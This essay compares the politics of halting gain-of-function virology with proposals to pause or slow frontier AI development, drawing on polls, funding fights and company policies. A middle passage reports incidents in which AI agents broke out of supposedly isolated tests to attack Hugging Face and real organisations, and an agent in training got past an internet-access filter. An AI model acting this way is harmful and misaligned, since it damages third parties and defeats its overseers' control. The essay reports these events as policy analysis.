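Before 2020, few people outside the field had heard of gain-of-function research. The pandemic made the danger of an escaped virus easy to imagine, and many Americans suspected that the Covid virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. Most scientists still think it spread from animals, but several US agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence.

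The pandemic would have strengthened the critics' position even if everyone had agreed on a natural origin. In August 2020 Casadevall and Imperiale, two of the best-known defenders of the research, conceded that the critics had been right about how vulnerable the world was to a pandemic. Even a natural pandemic is evidence of how much harm a laboratory accident might do, though not of how likely one is. Covid-19 was therefore good evidence about *L* in the break-even rule but, while its origin is unknown, weak evidence about *p*.

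Opinions about the origin of the virus also split along party lines. This partly solved Olson's problem, because a political party already has staff, donors and voters, so nobody had to organise the public from scratch. The New Atlantis argues that virologists lost because they treated the dispute as a technical matter for experts and never made their case to the public. This seems right but incomplete, because the case would have been hard to make in 2021, when virologists could point to no pandemic that the experiments had prevented.

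President Donald Trump ordered a halt in May 2025, and the NIH suspended dozens of grants that summer. ASM (2025), the microbiologists' society, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health". 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others studied antibodies and were not directly connected to enhancing pathogens.

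Opinion was more divided when the permanent policy followed in July 2026. ASM (2026) objected to its broad definitions and high penalties. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for over a decade, said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Practitioners also disagreed. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), a hospital infection-control director says that ending the funding removes a main defence against new diseases, while a consultant to operating theatres praises the emphasis on safety.

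The virologist Ian Lipkin and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff defended the research in the *Baltimore Sun* that August. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson accuses them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example where the dangerous kind helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. This is a fair challenge to anyone who promises new medicines, but it leaves out the CDC's use of the results to decide which strains to investigate.

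HHS presented the ban as a matter of what taxpayers should fund. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that the government should not fund research that could put the American people "at risk". This is easier to defend than a general prohibition, because refusing someone a grant doesn't take away anything they own. The department also stressed that work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests would continue. That work benefits identifiable groups, such as manufacturers and their customers. Only the scientific societies spoke for the tuberculosis patients who might have gained from the suspended projects.

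### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major developer stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

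The letter didn't ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so users would have lost only six months of improvements. It failed anyway, which suggests the main obstacles were competition between developers and the lack of anyone with authority over them.

The institute's statement of October 2025 was stricter but covered a more distant technology. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. Signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Nobody sells superintelligence yet, so a ban would not take a product away from existing customers, which probably helped to unite such different people. The agreement on mirror life also concerned something not yet sold, but the companies trying to build superintelligence expect it to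 be extremely valuable.

There is some historical evidence for acting early. In 1974 American scientists called for a pause on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers complied. The techniques had no practical use yet. A similar halt would have had many more opponents once the biotechnology industry had grown up around them.

By 2026 people more often discussed the pace of development. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" came out that July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to adopt only the first on its own. Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

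### Why developers ask for a slowdown and don't slow down

Wilson's scheme gives no reason to expect companies to ask for a slowdown that would lose them money. An invented example shows why they might. Two developers each earn 10 units if both keep going and 8 if both pause. If only one pauses, it earns 5 and its rival earns 12. Each pause also makes the world safer, which is worth 2 units to each developer.

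| | Rival keeps going | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to a developer that keeps going** | 10 | 14 |
| **Value to a developer that pauses** | 7 | 12 |

A developer gains by continuing whatever its rival does, but both would prefer the 12 units they get from pausing together to the 10 they get from racing. A developer in this position can sincerely support a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to stop alone.

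Anthropic's behaviour fits this description. Its safety policy once committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

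A less generous explanation is that a shared limit would protect today's leading companies from newcomers, which would make it client politics. Companies can also easily promise to use outside evaluators, since evaluators needn't slow anything down. This explanation and the more generous one could both be true. A useful test is whether a company supports rules that would erode its own lead.

AI developers have paused work after accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it responded with a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July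 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company had stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

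These accidents were closer to the feared danger than those of 2014 because they involved the most capable models acting outside their limits. Even so, the responses were much shorter and narrower than the funding pause. Hundreds of millions of people can keep using the same chatbot during a two-week stop in training, so such a stop is a poor test of whether the public would accept a real sacrifice.

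### What the public wants

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% called it "about right" and 8% called it "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". The center's own summary adds that eight in ten adults want the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

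Respondents can say that development is too fast without giving anything up or committing to any particular halt. Most of the same people also rated economic growth as highly important, and about half said this of promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in another poll that month, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

People also separate their own interests from society's. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and about the same share saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. The respondents were members of KnowledgePanel, which the polling company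 Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen addresses.

Some people who benefit from AI must therefore want it to slow down. If half of adults think AI is good for them and 64% think it is developing too fast, at least 14% must think both, assuming both polls are accurate. That is at least 28% of those who see a personal benefit, and the true share is probably much higher.

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults. Yet people under 30 were more worried about the speed of development than those over 60, and 65% of them called AI bad for society. Age is only a rough substitute for use, since young people may be worrying about their first jobs. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that liking chatbots leads people to defend faster progress.

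Someone can consistently use AI every day and want to slow it down, since a slowdown would take away only the next model.

### Who speaks for the users

No large organisation represents people who save ten minutes a day with a chatbot. Their main advocates are developers and investors. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. America's 115 million adult chatbot users could match that sum by giving 87 cents each, but Olson's argument explains why no one organises such a collection.

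The industry's money goes to both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. This is a fifth of the initial commitments to Leading the Future. The conflict between the two funds looks more like interest-group politics than like a few companies resisting everyone else.

Companies are imperfect representatives of their users. A developer earns money from the next model even if it's only slightly better than the last, so it has a reason to quote the total benefit of AI when the decision concerns the marginal benefit. It also has no particular reason to mention benefits that don't need frontier models, such as cures from specialised systems. Virologists had the same conflict of interest, since the scientists who explained the value of the ferret experiments were often those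 who wanted to do them.

Some of the people who would gain from a slowdown are easier to organise than the general public. Workers who fear for their jobs have unions. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern. People who live near a proposed data centre are directly affected by its noise, water use and electricity demand, and they can fill a town meeting. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in the country, and even more oppose them in their own communities.

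Olson's theory suggests that these local fights may slow AI more than fear of extinction does, because each opponent has more at stake. But refusing a data centre is a poor way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. It limits computing power for all uses, including safety research and ordinary customers, and the developer can usually build elsewhere.

### Rivalry with China

Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In late September he instead signed the voluntary White House accord with six technology companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, although Republicans gave it more weight than Democrats.

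The argument that a pause would help China also helps AI companies. It lets them oppose a pause by appealing to everyone's security instead of their own profits, which may get little sympathy. The argument can still be true, as in the earlier example of a reckless rival taking the lead.

In virology, rivalry with China has supported restrictions. Suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory strengthened the case against gain-of-function research, and the 2026 policy bars American funding for covered research with Chinese institutions. No one in the administration seems to worry that China will win a race in gain-of-function research. Other countries can usually read the results of such experiments in a journal, but a lead in AI may bring economic and military power that the leading country can keep.

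AI's greater benefits make a moratorium harder, most clearly by giving each of the two governments a reason to fear that the other will continue, even if both would be safer stopping. A halt that applied to both countries would remove most of this objection, but each would have to be able to check that the other had stopped.

### What kind of halt could win support

The two fields differ in much more than their benefits, so the value of AI's products does not explain all of the field's resistance to a moratorium. Virologists depended on public grants, had no large industry behind them and faced the public after a pandemic. The US government could not have stopped the ferret experiments by withholding money if private companies had paid for them. If the NIH paid for frontier AI, a president who wanted a pause could quickly impose one by cutting off the funding.

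The table shows how different the halts have been so far.

| Halt | What stopped | How long | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding pause, 2014 | Federal money for certain flu, SARS and MERS experiments | 3 years and 2 months, though planned for one | The US government |
| NIH suspensions, 2025 | 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis | More than a year, and still in force | The US government |
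| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training that prepares models for release | 2 weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |

Opponents of an AI moratorium often worry that a temporary halt would become permanent. The first two rows give this worry some support. The funding pause lasted more than three times as long as planned. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) confirms that the 2025 suspensions last until the new reviews are in place, so scientists can't shorten the halt by making their experiments safer. A long AI pause of that kind would be much more expensive, and a government would be under constant pressure to end it early.

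Supporters of a moratorium can point to the last two rows. A company that decides alone when its pause ends may stop only until the publicity fades or a rival releases a better model. These pauses may have been sincere, and OpenAI did give up a product by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the companies could require a longer halt.

The demands most likely to win support lie between a permanent ban and a pause that the developer controls. They let people keep existing models, stop only the next dangerous step, and set in advance the evidence needed to resume work. The October 2025 statement takes this form, although its condition of "broad scientific consensus" is vague enough for the two sides to dispute whether it has been met. OpenAI's proposal for shared checks at a series of capability thresholds also takes this form, and would cause much shorter delays if the checks were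 easy to pass.

AI's large benefits make a general ban unlikely while the danger remains a forecast, but a halt is still possible, since most Americans already say they want slower development and many of them use AI. A serious but survivable AI disaster might quickly make a ban more likely, as Covid-19 did in virology. The halt that followed could also target the wrong work. Critics of the ferret experiments spent years asking for limits on a handful of dangerous studies, but when a halt came with broad political support, about half of the suspended projects were on tuberculosis.
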